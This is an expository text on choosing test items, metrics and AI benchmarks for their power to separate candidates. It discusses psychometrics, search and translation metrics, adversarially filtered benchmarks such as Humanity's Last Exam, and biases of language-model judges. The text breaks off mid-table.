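Test makers can also select items for how well they cover the subject. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, used a search algorithm to assemble three 75-item tests of health knowledge. They optimised one for how strongly its items reflected a common factor, another for how well its items covered the subject, and the third for a compromise between the two. They found that the algorithm could balance the two aims well.

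### Tests of rank and tests of mastery

Whether a test needs discrimination depends on its purpose. A norm-referenced test compares candidates with each other, while a criterion-referenced test, a term Robert Glaser popularised in 1963, compares each candidate with a stated standard, such as recognising when a baby's fever needs urgent care. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, identifies two ideas behind criterion-referenced testing, absolute standards and a detailed specification of the content, which different people emphasised to different degrees. *Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972) notes that the definitions varied so much that the same test could belong to either type.

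James Popham and T. R. Husek argued in 1969 that scores on a criterion-referenced test don't need to vary. If every nurse has learned the fever threshold, all of them should pass a question about it. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, called this position an error because it means judging items by the statistics of one sample. Scores on an item may not vary within one class but still need to vary across the wider population the test maker designed it for.

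The two views can be reconciled. Suppose 20% of nurses know the fever threshold before training and 98% know it afterwards. Among the newly trained nurses, D can't exceed 0.07, so the question is useless for ranking them. But the 78-percentage-point rise after training makes it a very good question for telling whether someone has been trained. A test maker who calculated discrimination only among the trained nurses would discard it.

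Popham later made this a central criticism of the standardised achievement tests used in American schools. In an interview quoted by the blog *The Pentavirate*, he says that teachers spend the most time on the content they consider most important, so pupils do well on it, and test makers then remove questions on it because 80% or 90% of pupils get them right. *Greater Test Scores Often Mean Less Authentic Learning* (Gadfly on the Wall Blog, 2019) also attributes to him the claim that test makers may keep questions that 40% to 60% of pupils get right, but usually remove those that 80% or more get right.

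The arithmetic supports a weaker version of this.

| Pass rate | Standard deviation of the item | Highest possible D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.19 |

A question that 80% of pupils pass can still have very high discrimination, and its standard deviation is four-fifths of the maximum, so a test maker gains fairly little by replacing it. The pressure to replace a question is much stronger when more than about 90% pass, because even a perfect question can't then reach Ebel's threshold for a high discrimination value. A test maker can drop a question and still keep its topic. If nearly all pupils can add a quarter and a quarter, the test maker can ask for two-thirds plus three-fifths. The harder question would restore the spread, but it would no longer show who had mastered the basic skill.

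The best evidence would be a publisher's records of the questions it tried out, with each question's pass rate, independent ratings of its importance, and the reasons it was kept or dropped. Popham bases his argument on his description of publishers' methods, not on such records. He has also written in Kappan, an education magazine, that evidence for using these test scores to judge the quality of teaching is "essentially nonexistent". If he is right, schools should not use the scores for that purpose, but this doesn't establish that publishers removed the most important questions.

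Popham claims in Edutopia that many national tests contain questions that richer pupils answer correctly more often than poorer ones, and that such questions produce a large spread in scores because socioeconomic status varies so widely. This would be the effect Masters describes on a large scale, with family background as the second trait. But a gap between richer and poorer pupils isn't enough to prove it, since richer pupils may also have learned more of the subject. Testing the claim requires comparing pupils who know the subject equally well.

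### Selection by group difference alone

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long list of true-or-false statements, is an unusually pure case of choosing test items because they distinguish between groups. Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley began work on it in the late 1930s. For most of its clinical scales, they compared the answers of people with a particular psychiatric diagnosis with those of people without one, and kept statements that the two groups answered differently. A statement's content didn't need any obvious connection to the diagnosis. Psychologists call this method empirical keying.

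The method produced some "subtle" items, whose purpose is hard to guess. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* (2025) gives the example "I enjoy detective stories." Subtle items appeal to test makers because people can't easily fake an answer if they don't know what it indicates. Choosing items by results can also pick up real signs that a theorist would have missed.

A patient group and a comparison group differ in many ways besides the diagnosis, including general distress, which is common to many disorders. Nichols (2006), in *The Trials of Separating Bath Water From Baby*, largely defends the MMPI's clinical scales but acknowledges that many of their items are better at detecting that something is wrong than at identifying what it is. Fewer than 20% of the items on the schizophrenia scale describe psychotic symptoms. Of the 259 items used in eight of the scales, 101 appear in more than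 one.

Nichols reports that these scales correlated with one another at an average of 0.59 among more than 52,000 patients. Removing the shared items lowered the average to 0.29, but the shortened scales correlated only 0.74 with the originals. Some overlap is legitimate, because different disorders share symptoms such as poor concentration. But choosing items by comparing patients with healthy people favors items that detect any of these disorders, when the clinician may need to know which one a patient has.

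The scoring rule caused a separate problem. Chang (1994), in *Which Way is Up?*, describes an item to which 49% of depressed people and no one else answer "true". Answering "true" is therefore a sign of depression. But if the designers score whichever answer most depressed people gave, "false" earns the point, and the healthy group looks more depressed. Chang argues that eight of the 57 items on the depression scale of the revised test, the MMPI-2, have this fault, including one about sweating easily on cool days. After he published his note, a member of the development team said the team had known about the flaw early on but had kept its scoring rule.

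Some of these items may have another explanation. According to Nichols, the original designers added eight "correction" items to the depression scale to distinguish depressed patients from other patients who also scored high on an early version. If these are the items Chang objects to, a surprising answer key could have had a purpose, but it would still need evidence that it worked on new patients.

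The evidence for the MMPI's subtle items is mixed. *Treatment Correlates of the MMPI Subtle and Obvious Scores* (Scott, Schlottmann and Brunetti) found that several groups of subtle items added to what the obvious items could predict about how therapy went. But the study had only 25 clients and 22 therapists and tested several scores against several outcomes, which makes chance findings likely. *Validity of the MMPI Subtle Items* (Hollrah, Schlottmann and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the wider research and found conflicting results, serious weaknesses in the methods and no strong support for the subtle items. It also concluded that the evidence was not good enough to justify removing those items.

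The subtle items have not resisted faking quite as hoped. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* reports that people who are more intent on faking their answers to the MMPI's questions about psychological problems tend to score lower on the subtle items. That could help a psychologist detect faking, but it doesn't show that the items measure the disorders.

Designers can still choose items by results. They can build the answer key on one group and test it on another, which removes most chance differences. Some keys for personality questionnaires used in hiring have passed this check and predicted performance better than conventional scoring, although the correlations were small. A consistent difference such as general distress would still appear in the second group, as would a preference for longer answers, so designers also need a comparison group that shares the distress but not the diagnosis.

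## Metrics and benchmarks selected for telling systems apart

Researchers who compare search engines have to choose a set of test questions and a metric, which turns each ranked list of results into a score. Since 2006, one common way to choose the metric has been by its discriminative power, the share of system pairs whose scores differ significantly.

### How to compute discriminative power

Much of the data comes from TREC, a series of evaluation campaigns that began in 1992. Research groups run their systems on the same topics, and human assessors mark which documents are relevant to each topic. The metric then gives every system a score on every topic.

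For each pair of systems, the researcher takes the difference between their scores on each topic and tests whether the average difference could easily be due to the choice of topics. Suppose one system beats another by 0.03 on average over 50 topics, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√50, or 0.014, so the average is 2.1 standard errors above zero, which is just significant at the 5% level. With a standard deviation of 0.12, it would be only 1.8 standard errors above zero and not significant. A metric whose differences vary less from topic to topic therefore separates more pairs, even if its average differences are no larger.

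Tetsuya Sakai introduced discriminative power in 2006, using a bootstrap test, which redraws the topics at random many times to see how much the average difference varies. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) used a t-test like the one above. Its main data set had 129 sets of search results, or 8,256 pairs. Precision at ten, the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, separated 64.5% of the pairs. nDCG, which gives relevant documents less credit the further down the list they appear, separated 71.8% over the first 1,000 results.

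A metric with more discriminative power needs fewer topics to reach a reliable result, which saves a lot of judging. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that six contractors need two to four weeks to judge a few dozen queries.

A metric that gave random scores would separate only about 5% of pairs of systems at the 5% significance level, but Webber and colleagues point out that one that ranked systems by name would be perfectly consistent and highly discriminative. If it gave a system called Aardvark 0.9 and one called Zebra 0.1 on every topic, adding topics would only make the difference look more certain. A useful metric needs some discriminative power when systems really differ, but discriminative power doesn't show that a metric measures quality.

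### Why some search metrics separate more systems

Several comparisons had found nDCG to be the most discriminative metric. Webber and colleagues found that this was mainly because it was calculated further down the list of results. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, had a discriminative power of 0.603 over the first ten results and 0.676 over the first 100. At a depth of 100, the best and worst metrics differed by only 0.040, so depth mattered more than the choice of formula.

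Scoring more of the results list provides more evidence about each system, which legitimately makes the metric more consistent, but it also changes what the metric measures. When nDCG covers 1,000 results, 82% of its weight falls on ranks 101 to 1,000. A parent searching for advice on a baby's fever will probably read only the first few results, so most of the differences this metric detects are trivial to them, although a patent lawyer may need every relevant document. A researcher who picks the depth with the most discriminative power is therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, which kind of searcher the evaluation serves.

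Discriminative power can even rise when assessors judge fewer documents. Assessors can't read every document, so they judge only the top results from participating systems and treat the rest as irrelevant. With nDCG over the first 20 results, judging each system's top 20 gave a discriminative power of 0.669, and judging only the top five gave 0.675. That difference is not significant on its own, but the pattern recurred across many metrics and depths. The effect was stronger for recall and for the standard form of average precision, which divide by the number of known relevant documents. When assessors find more relevant documents than fit within the metric's depth, all the scores on that topic shrink, and so do the gaps between systems.

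Deeper evaluation also seems to have hurt one of the best entries, which had human help with its searches. It ranked second when the assessors and the metric both covered the top 100 results, but fell to the middle when the metric covered 1,000 and the assessors still covered 100. Its results were unusual, so other systems had probably ranked few of its lower-ranked documents high enough to be judged. Even so, nDCG's discriminative power kept rising or levelled off as its depth increased. Webber and colleagues found that evaluating beyond the judged depth was reliable for most systems, and they found only slight support for the idea that this bias explains nDCG's high discriminative power.

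### Testing an evaluator on known differences

Thomas and colleagues argue that researchers have put far more effort into improving scores than into checking whether the scores are valid. Hyperlinks are extremely useful for web search, but several teams in early web search experiments at TREC concluded that they did not help rank pages. More discriminative power would not have corrected that mistake, because the tasks and relevance criteria did not represent how people used the web.

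One recommended check is to build pairs in which one output is known to be better, for example by adding off-topic documents to a good list of results. A valid evaluator should prefer the original list, and the average gap in scores measures its sensitivity. The test gives credit only for differences in the right direction. Because the researcher controls the amount of damage, the test can also show whether worse faults produce larger gaps.

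*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) tested how well language models acting as judges could tell search rankings apart. It used human relevance labels to put search results in the best possible order, then made five more versions with deliberate errors. All 15 pairs of versions differed significantly according to the human labels. The best judge overall, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordered 12 of the 15 pairs correctly on one set of queries and 14 on another. When comparing real search systems, it missed a difference that was clear from the human labels and found a significant difference where the human labels showed no significant one.

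The judge also scored every search system built on a language model above the best possible order, which Balog and colleagues based on human labels. On the 2019 queries, one such system scored 0.747 with human labels and 0.947 with the judge, while the best possible order scored 0.892 and 0.864. The judge separated the two clearly but ranked them the wrong way round. This comparison favours the human labels, so the judge may sometimes have been right, but the labels would have to contain many errors to explain such a large reversal. The judge is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

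### Ties in machine translation

Machine translation researchers evaluate a metric by checking how well its scores match those of human experts. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that some of the statistics usually used to measure this match could reward a metric for showing differences that aren't there.

Expert translators score each translation by marking its errors, and good systems often produce several translations with none. In the 2022 English-to-German data, 53% of translation pairs had tied human scores, and in 40% of all pairs neither translation had errors.

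The organisers of the main annual comparison of metrics used versions of a statistic called Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs a metric puts in the same order as the human scores. In seven of the years from 2010 to 2020, they used

τ = (C − D − T)/(C + D + T)

Here C is the number of pairs the metric puts in the right order, D is the number it puts in the wrong order, and T is the number that the metric ties but the human scores don't. Pairs with tied human scores don't count. Declaring a tie can therefore lower a metric's τ but never raise it.

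Deutsch and colleagues show the problem with six translations that humans scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets six pairs wrong by giving different scores to translations that should be tied. The second metric still gets a perfect τ of 1, compared with 0.78 for the first.

MaTESe, which looks for individual errors, gave equal scores to 72% of the English–German pairs, and GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 for a score, did so for 70%. Under this version of τ, they ranked 16th and 15th out of 18. Breaking all of MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its τ from −0.459 to about 0.15, even though random choices contain no information about the translations. About half of those choices would match the human order, and the statistic penalises the rest no more than it penalises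 ties.

The version of τ used in 2021 and 2022 had a different fault, and ranked GEMBA-GPT-4 first and MaTESe second. This τ is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and in practice the average left those sentences out. A metric could therefore raise its average by giving tied scores on difficult sentences. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences, and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296 and MaTESe scored 0.281.

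Deutsch and colleagues propose scoring a metric by the share of all pairs on which it agrees with the human scores, including agreement that a pair is tied. In the small example, the metric with one mistake scores 0.93 and the one with six scores 0.60. Many metrics produce long decimals and almost never tie exactly, so Deutsch and colleagues add tie calibration, which treats gaps below a threshold as ties and picks the threshold that gives the highest agreement. With both changes, Metric-X came first, MaTESe fourth and GEMBA-GPT-4 sixth.

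The 17 real metrics had ranged from −0.573 to 0.381 under the τ that penalised ties. The repair narrowed that range to between 0.534 and 0.605, a large reduction even allowing for τ's scale being twice as long. Much of the earlier range had come from how often metrics produced ties, so a researcher who chose the statistic with the widest spread would have kept the faulty one. The narrow range is still informative, because it shows that the weakest real metric scored no better than a dummy metric that ties every pair, which also scores 0.534.

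### A discriminability score for AI benchmarks

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose several measures for judging the quality of AI benchmarks. One of them, the discriminability score, is

(standard deviation ÷ mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 0.02 apart)

The paper describes a score above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as minimal. Two invented sets of three scores illustrate the formula. In both sets, every pair of scores differs by more than 0.02, so the square root is 1.

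| Scores of three models | Mean | Standard deviation | Discriminability | Discriminability using error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.041 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The gaps are identical, but the benchmark with lower scores gets more than three times the discriminability, whether its scores are low because the questions are hard, obscure or wrongly marked. The last column shows that reporting the share of wrong answers instead of right ones would reverse the result, even with the same models and questions.

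One argument for dividing by the mean is that proportional gains matter. A model that rises from 20% to 30% answers 50% more questions correctly, while one that rises from 80% to 90% answers 12.5% more. But the second model also halves its errors, which may matter more to someone who relies on it. Sampling error doesn't justify favouring low scores either, since on a test of 200 questions the standard error is about 3.1 points for a score of 25% and 2.5 points for a score of 85%.

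Real benchmarks show the formula's bias toward low scores. Qian and colleagues ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks. On ARC, a set of science questions, the models scored from 56% to 95%, but its discriminability was only 0.11, the lowest of the 15. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions, they scored from 11% to 32%, and its discriminability was 0.31. ARC also did best on another of the paper's measures, based on how often a smaller model correctly answers a question that a larger one from the same family gets wrong. A developer who applied the recommended minimum of 0.2 would drop ARC and keep IFBench. That could still be sensible for comparing the strongest models, since a top score of 95% leaves them little room to differ.

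Qian and colleagues don't recommend using discriminability alone, and their results support that. When they kept the 35% of questions that scored best on it, discriminability rose from 0.34 to 0.48. But the model rankings from different samples of questions became less consistent, and their average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.50. The smaller number of questions doesn't explain the drop, because selecting questions at random left the correlation at 0.59. To make sure that the differences pointed in a sensible direction, they also selected for questions on which larger models beat smaller ones. This raised the correlation to 0.69, while discriminability only fell to 0.47.

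### Questions that current models fail

When a benchmark becomes too easy, a developer can spread the scores out again by collecting questions that current models get wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. A well-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test covering many subjects, so there was a good case for a harder one.

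Several leading models tried to answer each question that contributors submitted. The organisers rejected the question if the models succeeded, although a multiple-choice question could pass if the models did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts reached human reviewers. A prize fund of $500,000 gave contributors another reason to find questions the models could not answer.

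The first eight models in the published results for *Humanity's Last Exam* scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Under the Benchmark² formula, those results have a discriminability of about 0.42, which counts as good. But the paper warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Adversarial filtering can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly appears to fail. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models solve 80% of the others. Out of every 100 questions, the filter keeps nearly all of the 5 with wrong keys but only 19 of the 95 sound ones, so about 21% of the remaining questions have wrong keys. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, that share rises to about 51%, so human review has to be more careful as models improve.

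The review of Humanity's Last Exam missed some errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers, judging by published research. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, later found an error rate of 18% in its own check.

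In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so more than 668 questions already had correct answers. The corrections raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 12 percentage points across the text questions, and by 30 to 40 points on those where the question or answer had changed. Comparing the two gains suggests that about a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could affect scores.

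The faulty questions also spread the models further apart than the corrected versions did.

| Questions whose wording or answer changed | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the seven models' scores | 8% to 20% | 43% to 52% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Discriminability under the Benchmark² formula | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Much of the fall in discriminability comes from the higher average score, but the standard deviation also fell. A developer who selected questions by this formula would prefer the faulty versions. GPT-5.2 also rose from third place to first on these questions. The errors made all seven models look considerably weaker than they were, but no two models swapped places across all the text questions.

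These figures may exaggerate the errors somewhat. Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair faulty questions, although experts made the final decisions. Questions were probably more likely to be flagged if models disagreed with the listed answers, so correcting them would be more likely to raise models' scores.

The arithmetic strongly suggests that the filter concentrated errors, but hard subjects, prizes and hurried reviews could also have contributed. The best test would be to compare the error rates of accepted and rejected questions.

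The same comparison could show whether the filter favoured obscure facts. The submission rules allowed trivia and local customs, and one sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. A question can pass the filter because it needs difficult reasoning or because few texts mention the answer. Rare facts are a reasonable test of specialist knowledge, and the benchmark also emphasises mathematics that requires deep reasoning. But differences in knowledge of rare facts do not matter if people read the score as a measure of general reasoning.

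### Shared scoring and shared concepts

Developers can also check whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as other benchmarks on the same subject, another of the measures in Benchmark². But Thomas and colleagues warn that two measures may agree because a third factor affects both. For example, a search metric and users' clicks might both favour pages with the right keywords in the title.

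In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In part of the study, they used benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests) to test whether two benchmarks ranked models more similarly when both claimed to measure the same concept or when both used the same scoring format. A larger coefficient in the table means that sharing that concept or format predicts more similar rankings.

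| How the study grouped scoring formats | Coefficient for shared concept | Coefficient for shared format |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match or language-model judge | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Language-model judge or anything else | −0.058 | 0.526 |

When benchmarks were grouped by whether a judge scored them, having the same scoring method predicted similar rankings, but testing the same concept did not. When they were grouped into three formats, format and concept both predicted similar rankings, though format still mattered more. The judges scored free-form answers, so the type of task could explain part of the effect. But the judge is a more likely explanation, because free-form benchmarks scored by exact match were less clearly separated from multiple-choice ones. The test covered only three concepts, so the result may not hold for others.

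If judges share a preference for an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, benchmarks that use those judges could give models widely different scores, rank them consistently and agree with each other, all because of that feature.

A benchmark that uses no judge can also separate models by the wrong quality. BBQ is a test of social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because of poor reasoning as well as bias. The same check supported OR-Bench as a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. Its rankings were much closer to those of other benchmarks for excessive refusal than to those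 of benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

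## Judges required to name a winner

A prompt can make a judge exaggerate differences even if the judge was never trained to spread its scores. If a pairwise prompt accepts only "A" or "B", the judge has to name a winner even when the answers are equally good, and the verdict looks the same whether the gap is tiny or huge.

### What decides a close verdict

Suppose two answers to the parent of the feverish baby both recommend seeing a doctor at once and both handle medicine correctly. One is slightly better because it lists what to tell the doctor on the phone. A simple model of the judge adds up three things: the quality of the answer shown first minus the quality of the other (d), a lean towards whichever answer comes first (b), and random variation from one call to the next (e). The judge picks the first answer if

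d + b + e > 0

When the quality gap is large, the lean and the random variation rarely change the verdict, but they increasingly determine it as the gap shrinks. The table uses invented values, including a lean of 0.5 and normally distributed random variation with a standard deviation of 1.

| Advantage of the better answer | Wins when shown first | Wins when shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
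| 0 (equal answers) | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| 1 | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| 3 | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |

Showing every pair in both orders reveals a judge's bias towards one position and stops that bias from favouring either answer on average. But swapping the order doesn't remove a bias towards long or confident answers, because the judge can favour those answers in either position.

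A very steady judge has a different problem, because a win rate measures how consistently the judge prefers one model, not how much better that model is. If the judge always notices the advice about the phone call, a model that gives slightly better answers to 100 parents would win all 100 comparisons. A model whose rival told all 100 parents to wait until morning would have the same 100% win rate.

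### Repeating the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a judge's verdict varies when the same comparison is repeated. On each of 29 tasks, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same two answers 50 times. They also scored each answer alone 50 times on a ten-point scale. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. These differences were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median rate per task was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks.

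The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices amplify "non-existent quality differences".

That conclusion goes too far. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. If the judges had rated every pair as equal, chance would have produced an average gap of about 0.10. Both gaps are larger, which suggests that the judges rated some answers differently, though by amounts that most people would consider trivial. Yagubyan found no significant difference, but tested only whether one model's answers scored higher across all the tasks. That test could miss real differences if each model won about half the time.

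The judges weren't strictly forced to choose either, because the prompt allowed a tie. A tie was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on three tasks, but it wasn't GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict on any task. Asking which answer is better therefore seems to discourage ties even when the judge is allowed to declare one.

The 13.6% figure probably overstates the problem for current judges on ordinary pairs. Both judges were small models that are now old, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate. Setting the temperature (which controls how random the output is) to zero reduced the flips to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A majority of 11 votes matched the verdict from all 50 about 95% of the time. Repeated voting helped less with sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of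 20 cases, even with 20 votes under each prompt.

As the judge, GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan reports as a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that it may have favoured its own work.

### Equal pairs under three sets of instructions

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested judges on pairs of nearly equal summaries. Each pair was two paraphrased summaries of the same document, both written by the same language model. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. "Equal" here means that people usually saw no clear winner, not that the summaries were identical.

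Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the pairs under three protocols. The baseline asked for an overall verdict and a short explanation. The criterion-guided version told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The evidence-first version, which the paper calls Proof-Before-Preference, delayed the verdict:

1. The judge wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them.
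2. The protocol locked the notes so that the judge couldn't revise them to fit a preference.
3. The judge used only those notes to give each summary 0 to 5 points per criterion.
4. The totals decided the verdict.

| Protocol | Ties per 1,000 equal pairs, across the five judges |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 |
| Criterion-guided | 710 to 840 |
| Evidence-first | 824 to 937 |

Tapwal and colleagues describe the baseline judges as forced to pick a side, but the prompt they print lists "Tie" as a permitted verdict. The printed criterion-guided prompt is almost the same apart from its list of criteria, which seems too small a change to raise ties from none to more than 700. The baseline judges probably couldn't declare ties in practice. If so, the lack of ties is weak evidence about whether they could recognise equality. When both texts were identical, the same five models declared ties in 976 to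 987 of 1,000 cases.

When ties weren't allowed, the baseline judges split their choices fairly evenly, with each side winning between 450 and 550 times. But when labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program, Gemma, Mistral and Zephyr chose the one labelled as the language model's in all 1,000 pairs. Mistral and Zephyr still chose the same side every time after the researchers swapped the labels, so a preference for one source can't fully explain the result, and the quality of the summaries doesn't explain it either.

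Listing criteria did little to protect against the effect of labels. Under the criterion-guided protocol, Gemma's ties fell from 840 to 215 when labels were added. Under the evidence-first protocol, the five judges still declared between 825 and 925 ties, and their remaining choices were split almost evenly.

The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary in the baseline, 9% to 14% under the criterion-guided protocol, and at most 2% under the evidence-first protocol. This may be because a list of criteria gives a judge more ways to justify a preference, for example by treating padding as completeness, while having to quote evidence makes that harder.

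The evidence-first protocol's tie rate is close to that of the human checkers, which is encouraging, but a judge that called every pair a tie would score even better on this test. To find out whether the protocol misses real gaps, the researchers would need to run it on pairs with small, known differences. They did compare language-model summaries with much weaker ones from traditional programs, and every judge preferred the language model's summaries at least 970 times out of 1,000. But they don't say which protocol the judges used, and such large gaps would be a poor test of whether the protocol misses small ones.

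In an experiment by Usami and colleagues, stricter instructions made Qwen2.5-32B miss half of the real gaps. Adding up scores can also hide a gap. Suppose one answer to the parent leaves out the call to the doctor and gets 4 for completeness and 5 for conciseness. A longer answer includes it and gets 5 for completeness and 4 for conciseness. If their other scores match, the totals are equal and the judge declares a tie, even though the shorter answer is dangerous.

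### Fewer ties than people declare

Larger models also seem to declare fewer ties than people do. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used data from Search Arena, where people compare answers from two models with web search. Of 5,103 comparisons, people judged 20.5% to be ties between good answers and 11.4% to be ties between bad ones. GPT-4.1 judged only 4.25% to be ties on the same data.

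The instructions explain part of this difference. GPT-4.1's instructions were to declare a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. People could call two very different answers equally useful or equally bad, but GPT-4.1's prompt didn't mention either case.

The researchers also scored each answer by how many relevant facts it contained from a list GPT-4.1 wrote. They counted two answers as tied if their scores differed by 0.07 or less. The table covers the 3,475 comparisons in which people chose a winner.

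| Verdict compared with the human choice | GPT-4.1 as judge | Fact lists |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Opposite winner | 31.7% | 23.5% |
| Tie | 2.2% | 22.9% |

GPT-4.1 contradicted people more often than the fact lists did, 1,102 times against 817, mainly because it named a winner more often. When it named a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with people 68% of the time, compared with 70% for the fact lists. It had 436 more agreements and 285 more contradictions than the fact lists, so about 60% of its net additional verdicts agreed with people. Requiring a choice on these closer cases produced some useful information, but less than on the rest. GPT-4.1 named a winner in roughly nine out of ten comparisons that people had called ties.

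Human judges tend to declare more ties when two models are closely matched. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of models with at least 200 votes that named a winner on Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general chatbots. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall, but 21.1% for pairs in which each model won 40% to 60% of those votes. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the size of the winner's lead was −0.575.

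Dropping ties makes close contests look less close. Suppose model A wins 45 votes, model B wins 35, and 20 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A 56.25% of the votes, while counting each tie as half a vote for each model gives A 55%. In the closest tenth of contests in Lee's data, the leader was at most 13.3 percentage points above an even split when ties were dropped, and at most 10.5 when they counted as half votes.

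Suppose model A is better in 45 of 100 comparisons, model B is better in 35, and the other 20 are ties. A judge that can't declare ties has to pick a winner in those 20 as well. If it picks at random, A gets 55% of the votes on average, the same as if the ties were split evenly, but with more noise. If it gives all 20 to B because B writes longer answers, B wins 55 to 45. Forced verdicts on close pairs distort a ranking most when the same irrelevant preference consistently benefits one model.

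### Position preferences that look like ties

If a judge always picks the first answer, showing it each pair in both orders gives each answer the same number of votes. The result looks like a tie, although the judge never found the answers equal.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found that Qwen3.6-27B often picked whichever answer was shown first. They collected four votes per decision, using two prompts with the answers in both orders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of 2–2 splits from 19.06% to 38.75%. Across five sets of results at temperature 0, Qwen produced 929 of these splits, and in 905 of them all four votes went to the answer shown first. Each pair had a known correct choice, so the model missed real differences in these ties.

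The position effect was strongest on close pairs. Lowering the temperature increased ties by an average of 36.8 percentage points when Qwen had little or no preference between the answers at temperature 1, but by only 0.7 points when it clearly favoured the correct answer. The problem also depends on the model, since the share for Gemma 4 31B barely changed, from 6.88% to 7.81%.

A position preference can produce ties even if the judge usually favours the right answer. In an example from the paper, one judge picks the right answer 60% of the time in either order. Four votes then give a majority for the right answer 48% of the time, a majority for the wrong one 18% of the time and a tie 35% of the time. Another judge picks the right answer every time it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. Its average is also 60%, but four votes give a majority for the right answer 36%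 of the time, a tie 64% of the time and never a majority for the wrong answer.

Whether the second judge is better depends on what happens after a tie. If a person then examines the pair, fewer wrong verdicts may be worth the extra work. If a tie counts as a failure, the judge looks worse. Feng and colleagues estimated that cooling lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.88 percentage points when ties counted as failures, but raised it by 7.97 points when a coin toss settled them. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but the 9.84-point difference between them was, and it came entirely from how ties were scored.

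### When comparison finds a real difference

Scoring answers separately can also produce too many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. With four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

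Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs side by side and compared the results with its separate scores for the same answers.

| Method | Ties | Share of possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|
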